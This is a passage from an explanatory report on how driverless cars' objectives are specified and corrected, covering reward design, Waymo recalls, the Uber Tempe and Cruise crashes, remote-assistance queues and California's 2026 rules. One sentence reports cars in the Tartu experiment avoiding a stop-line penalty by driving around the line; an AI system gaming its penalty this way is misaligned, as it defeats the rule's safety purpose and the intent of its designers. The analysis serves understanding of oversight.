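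In simulated scenes where the other road users followed their recorded paths, a policy trained with self-play and thirty minutes of driving data caused a collision in 0.7% of cases, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitation system trained on 52 days of data. The collisions were also milder, with the share that changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars kept larger gaps and took longer to arrive, probably because people want to arrive on time, whereas discounting rewards a car for arriving as early as possible.

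The recorded road users could not react to the car, so these figures are weak evidence about real encounters. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate of collisions the car caused rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The demonstrations came from the paths of the data-recording cars, which the researchers considered the best driving available, so the method copies one fleet's style. Someone still has to choose the value of λ. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the approach for tying a car to recorded behaviour when self-play might find something better.

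Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, turn human likeness into a reward:

r = r(task) + α · log P(action | situation)

P is the probability, according to a model trained on human driving, that a person would take that action in that situation. Rare actions have large negative logarithms, so they are penalized more. With this model, the researchers could remove the reward for reaching the goal without losing performance. But likely actions are not always good. For example, if most recorded drivers exceed the speed limit on some road, this term rewards speeding there.

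### Ranked rules and learned rewards

Ranking the aims removes the need for weights. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system that considers lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort strictly in that order, so no amount of comfort can make up for a loss of safety. A strict ranking with safety above progress would keep the car parked, because all driving carries some risk. Such systems therefore set a threshold at which each aim counts as satisfied, and setting the one for safety still requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

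A more flexible version, the Rulebook, lets some rules share a rank or remain unranked against each other. The car then looks for the path that least violates the most important rules. This makes priorities easier to inspect, but people still have to agree on them. A car that ranks "stay on your side of the road" above "make progress" may wait behind a parked van until the van moves, while a car with the opposite ranking may cross the centre line to save a few seconds.

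Distelzweig and colleagues' planner generates 15 possible paths by rule, scores them for legality, progress and comfort, and hands control to a learned policy only when every path scores zero. This hybrid did better than either part alone in nearly all their tests. But their benchmark gives zero both for causing a crash and for failing to arrive, so by the parked-car test, any chance of arriving, however small, scores better than staying parked.

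Engineers can also infer a reward from expert driving or from people's choices between pairs of drives. Many of these methods learn only how much weight to give each attribute, so an engineer still has to list the attributes. Neural networks can learn the attributes too, but Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to check the learned reward without already knowing the right one, though their tests can catch gross errors. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, based on what people would pay for it. That would put all outcomes in the same unit, but it would also give richer people's time and comfort more weight, because they can pay more, unless someone corrected for income.

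### What companies disclose

None of the reward functions described here is known to control a commercial robotaxi. Gigaflow is a research system that Apple's team tested only in simulation. Plus' *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the company trains its autonomous trucks by self-play to prepare them for rare and dangerous combinations of events, but the method reveals little about how the company weighs a delay against a risk. Waymo's recall after the Phoenix pole collision revealed that its software uses a damage score, but did not include a formula. Outsiders mostly have to rely on recalls, investigations and the cars' behaviour on the road to infer what commercial cars are optimising.

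## Waymo robotaxis, school buses and closed freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offers driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas. When it recalls its software, it must describe the defect to NHTSA, and these descriptions sometimes show which goal the software prioritized. Five recalls filed between December 2025 and November 2026 involve situations that most learner drivers could handle.

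| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 | Software, finished 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| 17 June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Software, finished 29 June 2026 |
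| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Still in development in late November |
| 19 November 2026 | Mishandled directions from police at junctions | 4,488 | Software, finished 6 November 2026 |

Press reports give different sizes for the last two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, draws on the recall documents and gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, notes a report that gives 3,871. That number appears in the June filing and was probably copied from there.

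### Making way for a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm goes in. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) gives 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta.

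Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to move cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September, a car stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on while the stop arm was still out.

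These cars had detected the bus and begun to obey the rule. Their new predictions were presumably wrong, since a bus that is loading children isn't trying to go anywhere, and that was a competence failure. But the wrong predictions mattered only because the software ranked clearing the way above staying put, a misspecification that public documents seldom show this clearly. Waymo's fix addressed the ranking, so that the software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles over appropriately remaining stationary".

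The faulty priority also existed before it caused any trouble. The features for making way were in the software before August, but the behaviour appeared only with the new predictions. An engineer could have watched the earlier version stop for many school buses without learning that the ranking was wrong.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company thought its fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

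The illegal passes continued. NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

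The incidents after the update show that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have helped. The first known case came eight weeks before the end of the update, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query, including perhaps 36 weeks of term time. If 40 of every 100 incidents came before the fix and 60 after, the rate would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.7, even though the fleet was growing. But if the later incidents were concentrated in the first few weeks after the update, the rate might not have fallen at all. Waymo told reporters that it had received no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre noted, which is mildly reassuring, although citations cover only the violations that someone catches.

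Nobody has publicly established what caused the later incidents. The cars may still use the old ranking in some situation that the update didn't cover, or they may have failed to recognise a bus or its stop arm. NHTSA's query is partly meant to find the causes.

### Between the cones

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software was wrongly prioritizing "the avoidance of other freeway hazards" "and/or failing to recognize" that the car had reached a construction zone.

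That "and/or" covers two different failures. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception problem, or it may have recognised the zone and driven in to get away from something else, which is a problem with its priorities. The filing mentions only a failure to recognise the signs in Phoenix, but it leaves both possibilities open for the Bay Area.

It also doesn't identify the "other freeway hazards". A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge, where the lanes were "kind of all merging". Perhaps the software was avoiding vehicles that were cutting in, and the space behind the cones looked like the safest place to go. This is a guess, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose the software compares two costs:

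cost of staying = P(collision in lane) × harm

cost of entering = P(collision in closed lane) × harm + R

R is the penalty for entering a closed lane. In an invented example, a merging truck creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision with a harm of 100, so staying in the current lane has an expected harm of 0.1. The closed lane looks empty, and the software estimates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a collision there. That collision would have a harm of 1,000 because the car might hit a worker, so entering the lane has an expected harm of 0.01 before R is added. The car will drive through the cones unless R is at least 0.09.

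The 1 in 100,000 figure is the doubtful one. Crews close lanes partly because of hazards that approaching drivers cannot see, such as a trench or a worker standing behind a lorry. A closure is therefore evidence of danger that the car's sensors cannot detect, and software that judges the lane only by what it detects will underestimate the danger. An absolute ban on entering closed lanes would also be wrong, because swerving into an empty one is sometimes the best way to avoid a pile-up.

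Waymo could separate the two explanations by replaying each incident in simulation with the closure correctly labelled. If the simulated car stays out, the original failure was one of recognition, and if it still drives in, the priorities were wrong. The filing includes no such test, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be inside one, and gave remote staff more ability to help. Since Waymo changed both recognition and priorities, both faults were probably real, though a careful company that couldn't tell which one mattered would also have fixed both.

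Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. The recall documents that Rivers cites list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes three cars entering an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic behind them, known as a traffic break, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

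California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesperson said the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

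Waymo stressed, correctly, that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. That matters, but the company had now corrected this behaviour twice, after the Phoenix incidents and again with the June recall, and the behaviour had returned both times.

### Floodwater and hand signals

The flood recall began after an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping.

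Perception worked at least in part, but the rest of the failure is hard to classify. If the software badly underestimated the water's depth, it had a competence failure. If it put the chance of impassable water at, say, 20% and carried on, it accepted a risk that no sensible driver would take, and the fault lay in the objective. The problem may have been limited to fast roads because stopping on them also risks a collision from behind, but the filing doesn't give Waymo's reason.

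One of the November recalls looks more like a failure of competence. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. If the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, it needed to remember the instruction, as a human driver would, and changing its priorities would not have helped.

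### Why "stop for the bus" is hard to program

A sixteen-year-old can learn the school-bus rule in a minute, so it is fair to ask why a company with thousands of cars finds it difficult. Part of the answer is that the rule lasts for a while. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) concerns a car that "failed to stop and remain stopped". Driving software typically recalculates its plan several times a second, so remaining stopped is a decision it has to keep making. At ten calculations a second, a 30-second stop involves 300 of them. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly coming out as "go", and the errors were independent, the car would set off early at about 3% of stops:

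1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

Real errors aren't independent, and engineers can make a car keep a decision once it's made. But without that safeguard, a car may reconsider the same decision ten times a second, which a human driver doesn't do.

The school bus rule can conflict with other duties, such as making way for an ambulance or obeying an officer who waves drivers on, and the law largely relies on common sense to resolve these conflicts. People manage because they know what the rule is for. They can tell that a waiting bus doesn't need them to move, and that an ambulance with no other way through might. For software, someone has to set the order of priority beforehand, and Waymo had set one that was reasonable for ambulances but wrong for school buses.

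A rule forbidding the car to move while the stop arm is out would have prevented the failures of autumn 2025, in which the car had already responded to the bus. The rule would occasionally leave a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, but that risk seems acceptable near children. It would not help if the car failed to detect the arm. The Tartu experiment showed another way such a rule could fail, when cars avoided a penalty for touching the stop line by driving around the end of it.

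In its December filing, Waymo said that the cars' sensors for avoiding people kept working fully while they drove past school buses. But much of the purpose of the rule is to protect children whom nobody can see yet. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which is investigating, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. NHTSA's summary doesn't mention a school bus, but stop arms exist to prevent the same danger.

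### Recall as a way of correcting an objective

For most cars, a recall means a letter to the owner and a trip to a garage. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can change the software remotely, so it has no owners to notify and often finishes the repair before it files anything. All 3,067 robotaxis in the school-bus recall had received the new software more than three weeks before the filing, although Campus Safety Magazine wrote that the recall removed them from the road.

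The process starts when someone notices a pattern. In the school-bus case, this involved Waymo's own monitoring, a television station and a school district. Engineers look for the cause and change the software, and a company committee decides whether to send out the change immediately or with the next release. A separate safety board decides whether the problem calls for a recall. The company then reports the defect, the number of vehicles, the history and the remedy to NHTSA, which can ask for more information. After the flood recall, for example, NHTSA required an amended report because Waymo hadn't yet described a final remedy.

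This is a real-world version of the supervision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled, in which the principal keeps issuing a corrected proxy. Its great advantage over correcting people is that a single update can change how thousands of cars drive within days, but this also lets mistakes spread quickly. Unlike a careless human driver's error, the fault in the August release spread to the whole driverless fleet.

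Restrictions are faster to put in place than updates because nobody has to understand the fault first. Waymo restricted driving near likely floods on the same day as the incident. It took 56 days from the first known school-bus case to finish the school-bus update, and 79 days from the first Phoenix incident to finish the freeway update. Restrictions work like the hard constraints in the car example with speed and safety margin, but they make the service less useful.

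A recall report also describes a change to the software but sets no standard for how the cars must perform afterwards. None of Waymo's three reports from December to June includes a target such as a maximum number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with school buses. NHTSA can later investigate whether a remedy was adequate, but its current inquiry into the school-bus fix began almost a year after the fix was made. California was stricter about freeways, requiring Waymo to show that it has effectively corrected the problem before its cars return. The state's rules for driverless fleets let its regulator limit how many cars operate, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather, according to Automotive Fleet.

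### Crashing less and breaking rules

Despite these problems, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles, over the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel, Potter reports. The figures are Waymo's own, and Potter doesn't give the mileage or a margin of error. Even so, it would be hard to explain reductions that large entirely by a favourable choice of comparison.

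The underlying calculation is simple:

reduction = 1 − (fleet crashes ÷ crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles)

The uncertainty depends heavily on the number of crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had one. That is a 95% reduction, but if crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to over 99%. With 10 crashes against an expected 200, the reduction is the same, but the interval narrows to between 91% and 98%. The estimate for injuries is therefore probably more precise than the one for serious crashes, which are rarer.

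The expected number of crashes is more open to dispute. It should be based on the crash rates of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, and it has to allow for the minor crashes that people never report. An average over all of a fleet's miles can also hide a weakness in one setting. Waymo extended its service to freeways only in 2025, so a low overall crash rate is weak evidence that its cars handle freeway construction safely.

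A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still break rules that most drivers follow, because the two depend on different abilities. A robotaxi has no driver who might drink, text or fall asleep, and its sensors cover every direction at once. This could save many lives even if the software were poor at reading cones and hand signals.

Most violations also end without a collision, so they barely show up in crash counts. If each illegal pass of a school bus had a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting a child, a figure chosen purely for illustration, 20 passes would add 0.002 expected collisions, too few for any crash statistic to detect. At the same risk per pass, a fleet that met 100,000 stopped school buses a year and illegally passed one in ten would hit a child about once a year, and regulators who waited for crash data would learn of the problem only after a child was injured.

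Measuring violations directly would be fairer to Waymo as well as safer. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board reviewed how often they do before it decided on the December recall. The report to NHTSA gives neither that rate nor the rate for Waymo's cars. Both rates, along with the number of school buses the cars met, would show whether the cars break this rule more often than human drivers, which the published counts of citations and incidents don't show.

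## Human supervision of driverless cars: three incidents

A recall corrects a driverless car's software days or months after something has gone wrong. Preventing an imminent crash requires a person or system that can spot the danger and respond within seconds. Developers have given that job to a safety driver behind the wheel, to the car itself, and to remote staff whom the car can contact for help, and all three arrangements have failed on public roads.

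### A safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash, using the car's data and cabin camera footage.

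| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
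| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never identified her as someone walking across the road. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers had sometimes encountered people doing so.

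Those were competence failures, but Uber chose the braking rules deliberately. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not warn the driver when this delay began. Afterwards it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely, not if it would only reduce the severity of the impact.

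Uber introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. That was a reasonable worry. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about a year and a half, though not necessarily because of false alarms.

A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). If a car starts at speed v₀ and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v is given by:

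v² = v₀² − 2ad

Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching full force took 1.4 seconds. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the delay would have achieved little unless the car also braked earlier or more sharply.

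The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have intervened, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

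Uber had turned off the car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking and restricted its own, so it was relying on the safety driver. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos that would have shown her using a phone.

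### Is a nominal monitor worse than none?

People are bad at monitoring machines that almost never fail. The NTSB's review of research, most of it from 1982 to 2010, found monitoring lapses in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People were worse at detecting failures when failures were rarer. The recent experiment in which programmers checked a coding agent's work supports the same conclusion.

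The safety driver in the Tempe crash chose to stream a video, whereas participants in these experiments are usually trying to pay attention. The crash is therefore weak evidence about the limits of a conscientious observer, but better evidence of what can happen to someone who does this job for many months. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance.

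Better automation can still make a supervised car safer, but by less than engineers might expect. In a simple model,

accidents = f × m

where f is the number of dangerous errors the system makes per million miles and m is the share that the monitor misses. Suppose engineers cut f from 100 to 10, and the monitor, with less to do, goes from missing 20% to missing 60%. Accidents fall from 20 to 6 per million miles. The system has become ten times better, but the car is only about three times safer.

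In this example, removing the monitor and changing nothing else would raise accidents from 6 to 10. The argument for removal is that having a monitor can lead designers to leave out a more reliable safeguard, as Uber did when it restricted automatic braking. Without a monitor, the company might have to install automatic braking. If that prevented 85% of the 10 accidents, roughly the share in Volvo's simulation, 1.5 would remain. The company would also have to prove that the car could drive safely alone, instead of citing the presence of an inattentive person as proof of safety.

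Keeping both the monitor and the brake would reduce accidents further, to 0.9 if the two failed independently. The argument is therefore strong against designing a car that depends on a person's attention, but weaker against having that person there as well. It also applies only to a system that is already good. Uber's car in 2018 could not reliably recognise a pedestrian, so sending it out empty would have been reckless.

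Companies can also improve monitoring. Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that alerted both the safety driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. This takes a lot of labour, so it suits testing better than a commercial taxi service.

Waymo claims that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This suggests that a mature fleet can do without safety drivers, although the figure compares Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars carrying safety drivers.

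### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

A car with nobody at the wheel needs a default action for when it can't safely continue, such as pulling over to the kerb or stopping in its lane. Engineers call this action a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and they call the stable stop it ends in a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that "minimal" is too strong a word, because the stop has to reduce the risk of a crash but need not be the least risky option.

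On 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a San Francisco street against the signal. She passed in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About one-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

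Accounts differ on how far the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash and found that the car could not have predicted it, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman draws on the same investigation to argue that the car missed several warnings. It had tracked the woman as she stopped in the Nissan's path, and its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her. If it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, it would not have touched her.

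The dragging is easier to judge. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over makes sense after a side collision because it clears the lane and protects the stopped car from traffic behind. The woman was mostly hidden from the car's laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The car was already in the lane beside the kerb, but a mapping error helped to set it moving.

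The safety of a default like this depends on the diagnosis that triggers it, which is especially unreliable just after a crash because a person may be too close to the car for its sensors to detect. Staying still after a side collision blocks a lane and carries some risk of a second crash, but moving may kill a person under the car. A car that may have hit someone should therefore stay where it is until a person has checked.

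Remote staff in Arizona could have checked almost immediately. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". But the car was already pulling over by then. If it had waited ten seconds, they would have had a chance to intervene. It stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software classified as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

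Cruise recalled the software that November. According to NHTSA, the defect could make the car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

### What Cruise told regulators

Regulators supervise a fleet over weeks and months, and they depend heavily on what the company tells them. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it hired to review its conduct after the crash. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, and more than 100 employees learned of it before that day's meetings with officials. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud in the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

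Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. NHTSA received a copy within hours, and Cruise discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies. Journalists saw a version that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. Fortune (2024) reported that in early messages to some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

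Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm didn't interview the regulators and couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen. As Smith (2024) notes, the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company never got them back, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

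### Waymo's queue for human help

Cruise's car should have waited for a person to respond before it moved. Two years later, Waymo's cars did wait, but people could not respond quickly enough.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks early on out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

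Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had little trouble at first, but from about 5 pm they requested help far more often than usual. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Its cars recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Some accounts, including one from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but many cars must have stopped more than once.

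Remote human help works well when a single car needs it. An assistant may take a minute or two to answer, and the car blocks one lane while it waits. A fleet can share a small team of assistants as long as its cars need help at different times. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. In a power cut, however, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once.

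If cars send λ requests a minute to c assistants, who each take s minutes to answer, the backlog after t minutes is:

backlog = (λ − c/s) × t

A backlog forms when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 20 assistants each take two minutes per request. Together they can handle ten a minute. On a normal day, four requests arrive each minute, and the assistants are idle most of the time. If a blackout raises this to 16, the backlog grows by six a minute. After half an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 18 minutes. Twelve more assistants would prevent the backlog, but only if they were ready when the extra requests began.

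The waiting cars also made it harder to clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately is poorly suited to working out such an order.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for emergency crews. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The agency doesn't report whether these delays harmed any patients.

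Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars followed a rule that made sense for a single car, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. The company failed by assuming that a procedure from its early deployment would still work when hundreds of cars needed it at once.

Waymo has since let its staff mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. One decision about the area can then replace hundreds of questions about individual junctions. This makes much better use of people's judgement, although a mistake in marking the area could affect every car in it. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing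 for major incidents, but wouldn't give numbers.

### California's 2026 rules

California's DMV adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. They distinguish remote drivers, who control a car directly, from remote assistants, who advise it or give it a new goal while it keeps driving itself. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), both must have training and a valid driving licence, and be able to immobilise the car or bring it to a controlled stop. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. Foreign licences count, so companies can employ staff abroad, as Waymo does in the Philippines.

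Since 1 July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation. Officials near a car must be able to reach such staff just as quickly through a voice link. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). During the December blackout, the city sent companies two "avoid the area" messages about a fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a street that a fire crew needed.

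These rules should prevent another 53-minute telephone wait, but they do less to prevent the queue of requests from cars that caused it. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars, and the Assembly's summary mentions no minimum number of assistants per car. A company could answer every fire crew promptly while hundreds of its cars waited at junctions. Cars stuck in a traffic jam may also be unable to leave an area, even if the company quickly directs them to.

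Companies must now report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, including how long it was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a car counts as stuck only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of Waymo's long stops in December would not count, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. The state's utilities regulator separately collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats the details as confidential, and San Francisco has been unable to see them.

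San Francisco wants companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could also bring down the mobile networks that connect the cars to their remote staff.

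## Whose values a driverless car should follow

California's rules put a fire crew's need for a clear street ahead of a passenger's wish to drive down it. Most conflicts between road users have no such rule. A car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow street, for example, can give the cyclist more room only by moving closer to oncoming traffic. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person's safety, and one approach is to ask the public.

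### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to find out what people want a driverless car to do in a fatal crash is an online game launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a driverless car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and players chose the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving a group required the car to swerve.

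For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age, the result was:

P(spare the young) − P(spare the old) = 0.49

Players had to let either the young or the old die, and they spared the young in about 74.5% of these choices. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high social status, but less strongly. They had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the choice closest to ordinary driving.

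Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three groups. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern group includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also cared more about sparing women and less about sparing humans over pets. Players in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. Players in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally.

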